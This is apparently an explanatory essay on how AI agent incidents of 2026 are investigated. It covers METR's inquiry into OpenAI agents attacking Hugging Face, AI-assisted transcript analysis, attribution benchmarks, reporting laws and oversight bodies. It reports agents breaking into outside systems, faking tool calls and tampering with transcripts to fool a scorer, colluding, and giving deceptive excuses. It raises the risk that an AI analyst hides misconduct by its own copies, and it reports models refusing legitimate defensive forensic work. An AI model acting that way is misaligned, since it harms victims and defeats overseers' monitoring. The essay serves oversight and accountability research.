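In the first, OpenAI's filters against dangerous hacking flagged the models' answers in ExploitGym. This is unsurprising, since the test requires working attacks, which such filters should flag even when an agent follows the rules. But some of the earlier trouble began with harmless jobs. The agent that tried to break out through the package store on May 8 had been filling in a spreadsheet. A filter that looks for dangerous tasks would have had nothing to flag at the start of that job, though it might have caught the later attempt.

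OpenAI also measured how often models attacked systems outside their task when it added the instructions and software from its public products, and reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold. It describes these results as preliminary, and attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to the set-up of Codex, its coding agent, in another. A reduction that large would be very valuable, but it might not prevent every attack across a large number of runs. If the rate fell from 2% to 0.02%, 30,000 independent runs would still produce about six cases, with a 99.8% chance of at least one. Even a single case may spread if agents can recruit others.

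The third safeguard is a second model that reviews risky tool calls before the agent carries them out. OpenAI tried it on some of the transcripts from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This is probably the strongest of the three results, because the reviewer can block an action or ask the user about it while the agent is still working. But the test used transcripts of past actions, so the agents could not respond to being blocked. In July they spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer they only imagined was reading their transcripts, so they might have done the same with a real reviewer. OpenAI could test this by running the agents with the reviewer switched on. It would also need to report how often the reviewer stops harmless actions, since users may turn it off if it interrupts them too often.

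Even if all three safeguards work well for customers, they may not prevent another attack from inside OpenAI. The company says it often trains and tests models without them, partly to measure what a model can do without restrictions. It is relying on stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring for those runs. After the repairs of July 5 and 6, however, agents were back on the internet within two days.

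## Can AI systems be trusted to analyse the evidence?

METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack, including its estimate that about 700 agents joined in, rely mostly on AI systems that read the transcripts. People could not have read the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the time available, because many were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, the total would be 2.6 billion. A person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years. By METR's last visit, OpenAI was letting it process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to process a set that size in under seven minutes.

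### Dividing up the reading

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol both to find relevant passages and to interpret them. As a classifier, the model read every transcript in pieces short enough to process whole, looking for one kind of behaviour in each sweep. METR ran twelve sweeps of the full set, for example to find attacks on Hugging Face, attempts to delete messages, or attempts to warn a human. For each piece, the classifier listed the relevant entries, explained what was happening and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

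Other copies of the model then worked as analysis agents, reading the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest. They sometimes sent subagents to read whole transcripts and answer questions about them. The agents wrote up their conclusions with the most striking excerpts, and METR's researchers looked up and read some of these themselves. OpenAI's filters against hacking interfered with this work until OpenAI let the researchers use the model without them.

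The analysis used about $400,000 of API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. It produced well over 1,000 pages, and METR did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of the twelve sweeps, including the one for agents evading security checks.

### The errors METR caught

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR asked an agent to search for anything interesting, many of the agent's claims were wrong, although it did find some real conflicts between agents.

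The faked tool calls were particularly hard to find. Even a sweep specifically for tampering missed the fakes made by the message board's founder. METR thinks this is mostly because the faking was complex and happened in background processes that were hard for the classifier to follow.

Results also depended on the criteria the classifier applied. The final sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

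More worryingly, the analysis agents' summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under study. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and described it as "isolated diagnostics". The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and that agent suggested the first might have exaggerated the problem. It argued that the attacker had the approval of other agents on the board and that, for all the attacker knew, the repository's owner might have approved too.

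An investigator who relied on such summaries could easily take misalignment for an honest mistake, because the finding would include the agent's own excuse. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors it found.

The faked tool calls were meant to fool an automated scorer. METR's analysis agents were also automated, so a more skilful fake might have fooled them too.

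### When the analyst is one of the suspects

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR was asking copies of a model to report on misconduct by other copies. The model had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. METR worried that reading about this cooperation might make the analysis agents more likely to collude too.

METR did not notice any lies in the analysis and has no specific evidence that an analysis agent deliberately played down what it read. But it is not confident that it would have noticed, and it does not rule out deliberate deception. Most of the known errors look like carelessness, since the model had nothing to gain from inventing differences between datasets. The charitable summaries are harder to judge, because an agent could have written them either out of gullibility or because it was colluding.

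A dishonest AI analyst could leave out an event much more safely than it could invent one. An invented event would be hard to get away with if a person looked up the passage where it supposedly happened. For example, the agents that traced 93 of 100 messages to the actions that created them had to identify those actions, so anyone with the transcripts can check them. But a person would have to search billions of tokens to discover an omission.

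Claims that something did not happen are therefore the most vulnerable to omissions by the AI analyst. METR reports that agents very rarely reasoned about evading detection by humans, and it found no evidence of agents manipulating their chains of thought to fool the scorer. Both findings assume that GPT-5.6 Sol reported any such behaviour it found. OpenAI's researchers told METR that their own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable, but this work was still under way.

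### Naming the agent and the step

Researchers test AI analysts with failure attribution benchmarks. A model reads the log of a failed task, often one involving several agents, and has to name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the scores for agent and step need to be kept separate because an agent may act many times in one log, so a model can name the right agent but the wrong step. In a team of four equally error-prone agents, guessing would identify the right agent a quarter of the time.

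This line of research began with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, some from teams of agents designed by an algorithm and some from teams designed by people. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the original step accuracies were 25.5% on one group and 8.8% on the other.

Later methods do better. *AgenTracer* introduced a small model that was trained for this task and beat much larger general models on Who&When. *FALAT* (2026) traces how decisions, tool results and messages depend on one another, and reports some of the strongest results on the benchmark.

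However, the logs in Who&When average only 22 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, which 22 graduate students labelled. It also introduces a method that uses summaries to find suspicious steps, retrieves their original text and checks whether an earlier instruction already contained the error.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
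|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams designed by an algorithm: *FALAT* | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Who&When, teams designed by people: *FALAT* | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| All 1,140 long runs: DeepSeek V4 Flash with the method by Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| 200 of the long runs: GPT-5.6 Sol reading each log in one go | 53.0% | 17.0% |
| The same 200 runs: GPT-5.6 Sol with the method by Zhang and colleagues | 64.5% | 30.0% |
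| Agreement between two human annotators on a long run | 66.1% | 40.3% |

The 51.1% is only 10.8 percentage points above the 40.3% that would come from always naming the agent role most often at fault in that type of task. The *FALAT* method found the right step in up to 46.0% of the Who&When runs but in only 2.8% of the long runs, though with a different underlying model.

The human annotators often disagreed too, with 38.1% of their paired answers more than 20 steps apart. A long failure may not have one step that everyone would call the cause, so a model can't be expected to score 100%. METR also mostly asked GPT-5.6 Sol easier questions, such as whether a passage showed a certain behaviour. But METR's transcripts were far longer than these logs, and the benchmark results are a good reason to distrust an AI analyst's account of where a long chain of events began.

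The cause of a failure may also not be what investigators of misconduct most need to know. Under the rules of Zhang and colleagues, if an agent faithfully carries out a bad instruction, the cause is the instruction. This makes sense for a badly planned trip. But investigators who applied the rule to the Hugging Face attack could trace the cause to an agent that posted an assignment and overlook that the agents that accepted it knew it was out of bounds.

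### High scores for the wrong reasons

Some benchmark answers are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found the same crash in 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from agent teams designed by people. The model provider's content filter rejected a request, and the experiment's script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. For 25 of these runs, the benchmark names an agent as the cause, most often the one that browses the web, so a model that correctly blamed the software would be marked wrong.

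*Who&When Pro* avoids such doubts by creating its 12,326 failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the altered runs that then failed. They therefore know which step caused each failure.

But inserted errors can leave traces unrelated to their content. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that uses only the words in one step at a time, so it can't detect that an agent claims to have found a book that was missing in an earlier step. Yet it identified the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's agent systems. On one of these systems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 identified it in only 56% to 59% of runs.

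In that system, the agent's recorded reasoning nearly always stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on the benchmark's answers learned to rely on this pattern and scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most nine.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with natural ones. A word classifier of the same kind and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% on it overall, but the classifier got 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones right, while GPT-4.1 got 48.1% and 54.5%. Some of this difference may come from the subject matter, since all the coding failures were inserted. But real incidents involve natural errors, so an investigator who picked an analyst by its overall score could choose poorly.

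### When most alarms are false

As with probes for deception, most of a classifier's alarms may be false when the behaviour is rare, which can badly distort a count. In an invented example, investigators scan 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% contain an attempt to deceive a person. The classifier flags 90% of the transcripts with an attempt (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

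| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts with an attempt | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 transcripts without one | 495 | 9,405 |

The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%.$$

If the investigators reported all 585 alarms as attempts, they would overstate the problem almost sixfold. For a behaviour found in 58% of transcripts, about 96% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. METR's count of agents that joined the attack is therefore probably much more reliable than its counts of rare behaviours. METR's search for agents that considered warning a human produced ten hits, of which three to six were real. A pattern search for messages from scripts that agents had set up to spy on the scorer produced 351 matches, and METR expects most of them to be false alarms.

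If investigators know how accurate the classifier is, they can correct the total:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In this example, the formula gives the correct rate, $(0.0585 + 0.95 - 1)/0.85 = 1\%$. But if the investigators estimate the specificity as 94% instead of 95%, the result falls below zero. When a behaviour is rare, having people read the flagged passages is safer.

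Reading the flagged passages won't reveal the ten attempts that the classifier missed. These are scattered among 9,415 unflagged transcripts, and a random check of 100 transcripts has about a 90% chance of finding none of the ten.

### Checks that help

A better way to measure misses is to plant known events in copies of the transcripts and count how many the classifier finds. If it finds 18 of 20, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%. The planted events have to look natural, or the classifier may detect them too easily, as with the inserted errors that Xu and Gao studied. Investigators could also plant a plainly malicious act with an innocent-sounding excuse to see whether the analyst's summary repeats the excuse.

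A second model from another developer would have less reason to protect GPT-5.6 Sol, and it could also reduce false alarms. In the invented example, if a second classifier is equally accurate and its errors are independent, about 77% of the transcripts that both flag are real cases, but 19 of the 100 attempts are not flagged by both. If both models make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that combining several automated readers does not by itself make attribution reliable. People can still use disagreements between the models to decide where to look first.

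A developer that does not want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor could run a model with public weights on its own machines. With the method by Zhang and colleagues, one such model, Kimi K3, found the right step in 31.5% of the 200 long runs, about as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The random sample that people label without seeing the AI's labels should include both flagged and unflagged passages. METR found spot checks difficult because messages and reasoning made little sense without a lot of context, so reviewers need time to read the context around each passage. At least two people should judge each passage against a written definition, since the human annotators of the long runs disagreed a third of the time about which agent was responsible.

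Every claim in an AI analyst's report should link to the exact place in the raw record that supports it. This makes errors quicker to find but doesn't prevent them. When Zhang and colleagues added an automatic check of their method's answers and cited evidence, the share of valid answers rose from 89% to 97%, but in 197 of 200 cases the check made no difference to whether the method found the right step. A claim that something never happened has no passage to link to, so the report should list what the analyst searched and how many planted events it found there.

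*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a named person make any attribution that changes a repair, alters a reported result or assigns responsibility to an organisation. The record should show that decision separately from the AI's proposal, so that later readers can see whether the person changed anything.

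## Who investigates, and what are they allowed to see?

The person who approves a finding usually works for the company whose model misbehaved. That may not matter much if the agent deleted a script on the company's own computers, but it matters more if the agent broke into someone else's or if the finding could delay a product. Outsiders can investigate too, but some can obtain much more than others without the developer's consent.

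| Investigator | What it can get without the developer's consent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | All the records it kept | It judges its own conduct |
| A hired security firm | Public traces | The client chooses what else it sees |
| Invited researchers | Public traces | The developer sets the terms |
| The victim | Its own logs, and more if a court orders the developer to hand documents over | It can't see the agent's reasoning |
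| A regulator, prosecutor or legislature | Documents and testimony within its legal powers | It may arrive late and lack technical staff |

### The developer's own inquiry

Only the developer holds the transcripts, the training records and the weights, so anyone else who investigates depends on what the developer kept. The developer also decides where to look. A developer can miss an incident without hiding anything, as Anthropic did in July 2026, when it scanned about 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins by its models.

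Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to send to METR. It included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these, found the same four incidents again and reported nothing else as serious. No outsider could have searched so broadly. But finding all four known cases is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 50%, and Anthropic was relying on Claude to report misconduct by Claude.

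The developer also decides how serious an incident was. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model in the January test accidentally broke its target and tried eight times to quit. When it couldn't, it attacked an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information. Anthropic says it is less concerned about this case than about the other three, and points to the attempts to quit. The person whose information was viewed might rank the four cases differently, even though Anthropic's judgement of the model may be fair.

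Developers that don't look for unexpected AI behaviour have nothing to disclose. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, the former US defence official Gregory Allen told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." He added that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is.

### Hired firms and victims

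A company that suffers a break-in often hires a forensic firm, as Hugging Face did. The firm has skills the company lacks, but it can't force anyone to give it evidence. Companies often hire such firms through their lawyers, partly to try to keep the findings confidential if somebody sues. A thorough investigation may therefore leave little on the public record.

Victims control their own logs and have a strong reason to investigate, but they may struggle to get the tools. Hugging Face asked Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models for help with its defence, but they refused. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the models' safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". Hugging Face then turned to a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

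METR had the same trouble with OpenAI's filters, but it was working inside OpenAI, which gave it a version without them. A company under attack has nobody to ask for such a version. Developers could approve forensic teams in advance and give them access within minutes, which seems like an easy improvement.

Some victims don't know that anything has happened, so they have no reason to save their logs. BTPM reports that the three companies in Anthropic's July disclosure didn't know about the break-ins until Anthropic found them.

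A victim that knows about the incident can sue, and a court can order the developer to produce documents. This can take years, and a settlement may end the case before any evidence becomes public. A victim can also go to the police, though American prosecutors can decline a case. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who runs a security company, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint, which is roughly how some other countries' systems work.

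Computer crime laws also usually require that somebody gained access knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have wanted these break-ins. A criminal inquiry would therefore probably focus on what the staff knew and when. It could establish why OpenAI let its test continue on June 27 without explaining why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

Insurers could also investigate. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. An insurer can refuse to pay a policyholder that kept no records, which gives companies a reason to save transcripts before anything goes wrong, though it has no power to search a developer's files.

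### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of misbehaviour by their agents and submit the most serious cases to deeper investigation. The Decoder reports that METR ideally wanted independent researchers to do this work. On July 29, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack.

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

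The agreement allowed them to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them meant for public use?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did this change?
5. Did the agents try to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

METR says that the first six questions resemble ones from its own proposal, and that OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh is reasonable, because ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the test's targets cannot be broken into by the intended route. But it directs attention to a cause outside OpenAI's training, and the agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

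It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards of May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

METR took no fee but accepted free API credits for its analysis. OpenAI agreed that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. It allowed METR to publish only 30 raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the removals METR marks in the text.

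OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR stands by its conclusions, but writes that it knew a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions.

Critics thought these terms were far too restrictive. Three people had six days to study an event in which agents had gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. They could not query the model behind about 95% of the attackers, so they could not test their explanations by rerunning it. They also could not ask the questions that matter most for the future. Some critics also refused to call the work independent, because OpenAI doesn't need to censor METR if it can choose not to invite METR to investigate the next incident. They wanted a law that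 would require companies to let investigators in after any sufficiently severe incident.

METR's report argues the opposite. It says that bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable, that OpenAI was forthcoming, and that the exercise sets an excellent precedent. The return visits support this, because OpenAI gave METR more data without being obliged to, which let METR correct several errors. METR published about six weeks after the attack ended, and an inquiry that relied on court orders might not have received the transcripts by then.

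The critics are right about the report's scope, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have dictated its contents. METR reported that hundreds of agents joined an attack they knew was out of bounds, and that some had falsified their own records. METR's answers to the seven questions deserve a fair amount of trust. But people who hear that independent investigators examined the attack may wrongly assume they also examined its cause in training.

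### Broader terms at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) said the company planned to have METR review its models' break-ins, and Anthropic had signed an agreement by September 9. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports the main terms, which are broader than OpenAI's. METR has also done other work on Anthropic that is easy to confuse with this investigation.

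| METR's work | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, conversations with nine researchers |
| Anthropic: the four break-ins | Eight weeks, extendable | Broad access, including transcripts from outside the incident period and employees free to share confidential information |
| Anthropic: part of its August risk report | A fairly light review | The internal risk report only |
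| Anthropic: the speed of its AI research | About 11 weeks | Internal data and interviews with employees |

Access to transcripts from other periods is probably the most important improvement. It should let METR investigate whether the break-ins are part of a wider pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. Eight weeks is also long enough for people to check more of what AI analysts report.

The other two projects show how much control a developer can keep over publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. They agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in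 future.

Anthropic redacted much more of the study of its research speed, which METR published on November 5. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the withheld details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

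That defence is weaker for an incident report. Describing what Claude believed when it uploaded a malicious package would not help a competitor train a better model, but describing the training that made it reckless might, so a developer will have most reason to redact the section on causes. As a compromise, a second team of outsiders could read the full version and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

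METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four break-ins by November 6. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they had just ended. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that the November 5 report is separate.

Anthropic offered broader terms only six weeks after OpenAI's agreement, which is some evidence for METR's argument about precedent. But companies follow this precedent voluntarily, so it will last only as long as they find it useful. The next developer might fear worse findings and return to narrower terms or invite no investigators at all.

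### What companies have to report

Laws in Europe and the United States now require some AI incidents to be reported, mainly by the developer to a public body. None of these laws provides for an independent team to be sent to the developer after every serious incident.

| Rule | Trigger | First report due | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | August 2, 2026, with related duties later |
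| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | January 1, 2026 |
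| New York, RAISE Act | Largely follows California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. An ordinary coding agent usually isn't high-risk, so the deletion of the security team's script would not be covered. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the duty depends on harm, so a flaw that lets an attacker take over an agent falls outside it until somebody suffers serious harm.

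The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect in July 2026. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that it delays the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, while the reporting duty applies from August 2, 2026. The delayed chapter contains both the duty to keep logs and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much the reporting duty can achieve before the delayed requirements apply.

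The code of practice is more relevant to the incidents of 2026, because it covers the models themselves and lists cyberattacks. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, and the law behind the code binds developers of the most capable models. After the first report, a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

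California's list of critical safety incidents is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. No such harm has been reported from the attack on Hugging Face. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

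OpenAI's lawyers could argue about almost every part of that last definition. The agents did falsify records, but they aimed to fool a scorer that didn't exist. They were in a test, but it measured hacking, not deception. Whether they increased the risk of a catastrophe is a matter of opinion.

Europe's rules raise a similar doubt, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The internal research model never reached the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already public. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20. If all the rules had been in force and had applied, then counting from that date, it would have had to report by July 23 in New York, July 25 to the AI Office and August 4 in California.

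Those deadlines run from the day the company finds out. Anthropic's model broke into an outside system in January, but the deadline would have run only from August, when the company found out. A company that monitors its agents badly may therefore report fewer incidents, and report them later, than one that monitors them well. Requiring companies to search past transcripts after a serious incident elsewhere, as Anthropic did voluntarily, would reduce this advantage.

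### Saving the evidence and opening the model

A report is of limited use to later investigators if the underlying records are gone. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters the AI system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The code of practice requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but it doesn't require them to have saved every transcript.

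The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act's logging rules don't specify fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or work that one agent passes to another. Six months may also be too short for an attack that develops slowly. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence.

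European authorities have the strongest rights of access on paper. For high-risk systems, they can obtain documentation, training data and, in some circumstances, source code. The AI Office can also request access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it. The code calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Neither California's nor New York's law appears to give the state direct access to a model after an incident or to require developers to save complete transcripts. California does protect employees who report serious dangers, and they may know of records that an outsider would not think to request.

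American regulators can use older powers. On September 30, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The FTC can demand documents and sworn testimony, normally to find out whether a company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly. It might establish that a developer's claims about its sandboxes were false without learning why an agent left one.

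Foreign governments have less leverage. The Australian authorities can examine the access logs of the Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June. But the agent's transcript belongs to an American company, and an order from an Australian regulator or parliamentary committee may be hard to enforce in the United States. An Australian inquiry could therefore find out what the agent accessed much more easily than why it did so.

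### The air accident model

Some critics of METR's terms want a body with the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. The board's access doesn't depend on an airline's consent. It is also separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes and enforces the rules for flying. The president nominates the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Despite these safeguards, the president removed a member in 2025.

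The aircraft's operator has to preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take charge of them. The board can enter the site, inspect records, order tests and subpoena witnesses. The airline and manufacturer usually take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board directs their work. In the METR inquiry, the company under investigation set the dates, and METR could answer only the questions the two had agreed on. An AI board would still need OpenAI's engineers, but it would decide what to ask them.

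The board looks for the probable cause of an accident and leaves punishment to others. The law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's conclusions as evidence, though they can use its investigators' factual findings. This gives witnesses more reason to be candid. The board can't order anyone to follow its safety recommendations, but the Department of Transportation has to respond to them within 90 days.

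It also has an established way to handle sensitive records. Investigators listen to the cockpit voice recording, but the board is not allowed to release the audio to the public. It publishes the parts of the transcript relevant to the accident. An AI board could treat chains of thought the same way, and would itself choose which excerpts to publish. OpenAI's limit of thirty seems arbitrary by comparison.

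There are good arguments against simply copying the NTSB. Agents misbehave more often than aircraft crash, and mostly out of sight, so an AI board would need a threshold for taking a case. A major air accident inquiry often takes a year or more, during which a developer may replace a model several times. Aircraft also carry standard flight recorders, while agents' records have no common format. Many people with the right skills work for the companies the board would investigate.

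Secrecy is also harder to manage. A board that held copies of model weights and working attack methods would be an attractive target for spies. The board could reduce the risk by keeping that material at the developer's premises and running its experiments there, but investigators would then have to check that the developer had given them the right model.

Separating cause from blame could also leave victims feeling that a company had escaped responsibility by cooperating. Courts and regulators would therefore still need to run their own inquiries, without using witnesses' interviews with the board against them.

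The objections about speed and numbers are reasons to change the board's design, for example by adding short interim reports and a high threshold, but they don't weaken the case for its main powers. A rule preserving the transcripts and weights after a serious incident, and a right for outsiders to test the model, would have removed the greatest weakness of the METR inquiry. Governments could adopt both before deciding whether to create a new agency.

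### What an incident database can show

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect reports of AI incidents, largely from news coverage and voluntary submissions. They are useful for finding examples, noticing new kinds of failure and checking whether a supposedly unique event has happened before.

Incident databases are a poor guide to causes. Ezell and colleagues observe that because contributions are voluntary, they usually leave out sensitive evidence such as the chain of thought. An entry might record that a coding agent deleted a security script but not whether the agent knew what the script was. If 50 entries describe similar deletions, readers still can't tell how many were mistakes.

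The databases can't show how often agents misbehave either. If people run agents $N$ times, a share $p$ of the runs cause an incident, and a share $d$ of the incidents reach the database, the expected number of entries is

$$R = N\,p\,d.$$

Suppose the number of entries triples in a year. If use has doubled and journalists now pick up a 50% larger share of incidents, those two changes explain the whole rise ($2 \times 1.5 = 3$), and agents are no more dangerous than before. Trout and colleagues try to correct for growing use by comparing an index of incidents with an index of AI use, though they acknowledge biases in both. Nobody has a good estimate of $d$, which probably jumped in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic and others to search.

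Near misses are especially likely to be absent from databases built from news reports. The network scan of June 27 was a warning of the Hugging Face attack, but people compiling such a database would have had no reason to include it at the time. In aviation, NASA collects such warnings through a voluntary scheme. Pilots report to NASA because it doesn't regulate them and removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Trout and colleagues propose a similar anonymous database at NIST, the US standards institute, and mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. They also want insurers to pool their claims data.

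Keeping companies anonymous would be harder with AI. Over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues, so a few technical details may be enough to identify the company. This concentration also makes sharing more valuable, because a flaw in one model can affect thousands of customers.

### A form for agents

Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a security incident report should record when the system is an agent. They focus on attacks against agents, but say the same description could help with incidents the agent caused, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of their suggestions concern the difference between what an agent could do and what it did.

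| What to record | What it would add in the case of the deleted script |
|---|---|
| Messages, reasoning and tool calls over the whole run | Whether the agent read the line naming the security team first |
| Every read from and write to memory | Whether an earlier session had left a note calling the script obsolete |
| Source and version of outside data | Who wrote that note, and whether somebody had altered it |
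| Intended and actual autonomy | Whether a person had approved the deletion |
| Permitted and actual tool use | Whether the agent used rights it did not need |
| Identity used for each tool call | Whether it acted as the engineer or under its own account |
| Messages and delegation between agents | Whether another agent had assigned the clean-up |

An investigator with these records could test most of the explanations for the deletion, but today's database entries rarely include these records. The proposal is still a preliminary list and doesn't settle which fields should be compulsory, how long to record before and after an event, or how to store so much data cheaply in a form the agent can't alter.

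Detailed reports also create risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that somebody could attack a company just to make it disclose its secrets in the report that follows. An attacker could also compromise an agent that files or analyses reports. They therefore suggest that standard reports avoid free text and use broad categories, each containing enough incidents that no single company stands out.

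Reporting only broad categories would protect companies and make reports easier to count, but it would remove much of what explains an unexpected action. The first investigators of DeepSeek R1's concealment, for example, would have had no category for the explanation that the model was trying to be consistent with an earlier copy of itself. Broad categories are suitable for a public database, while full transcripts are better kept for investigators with a duty of confidentiality. Ezell and colleagues therefore make separate recommendations for what companies should include in a report and what they should retain for investigators who ask. This works only if someone has the right to ask and the company still has the records.
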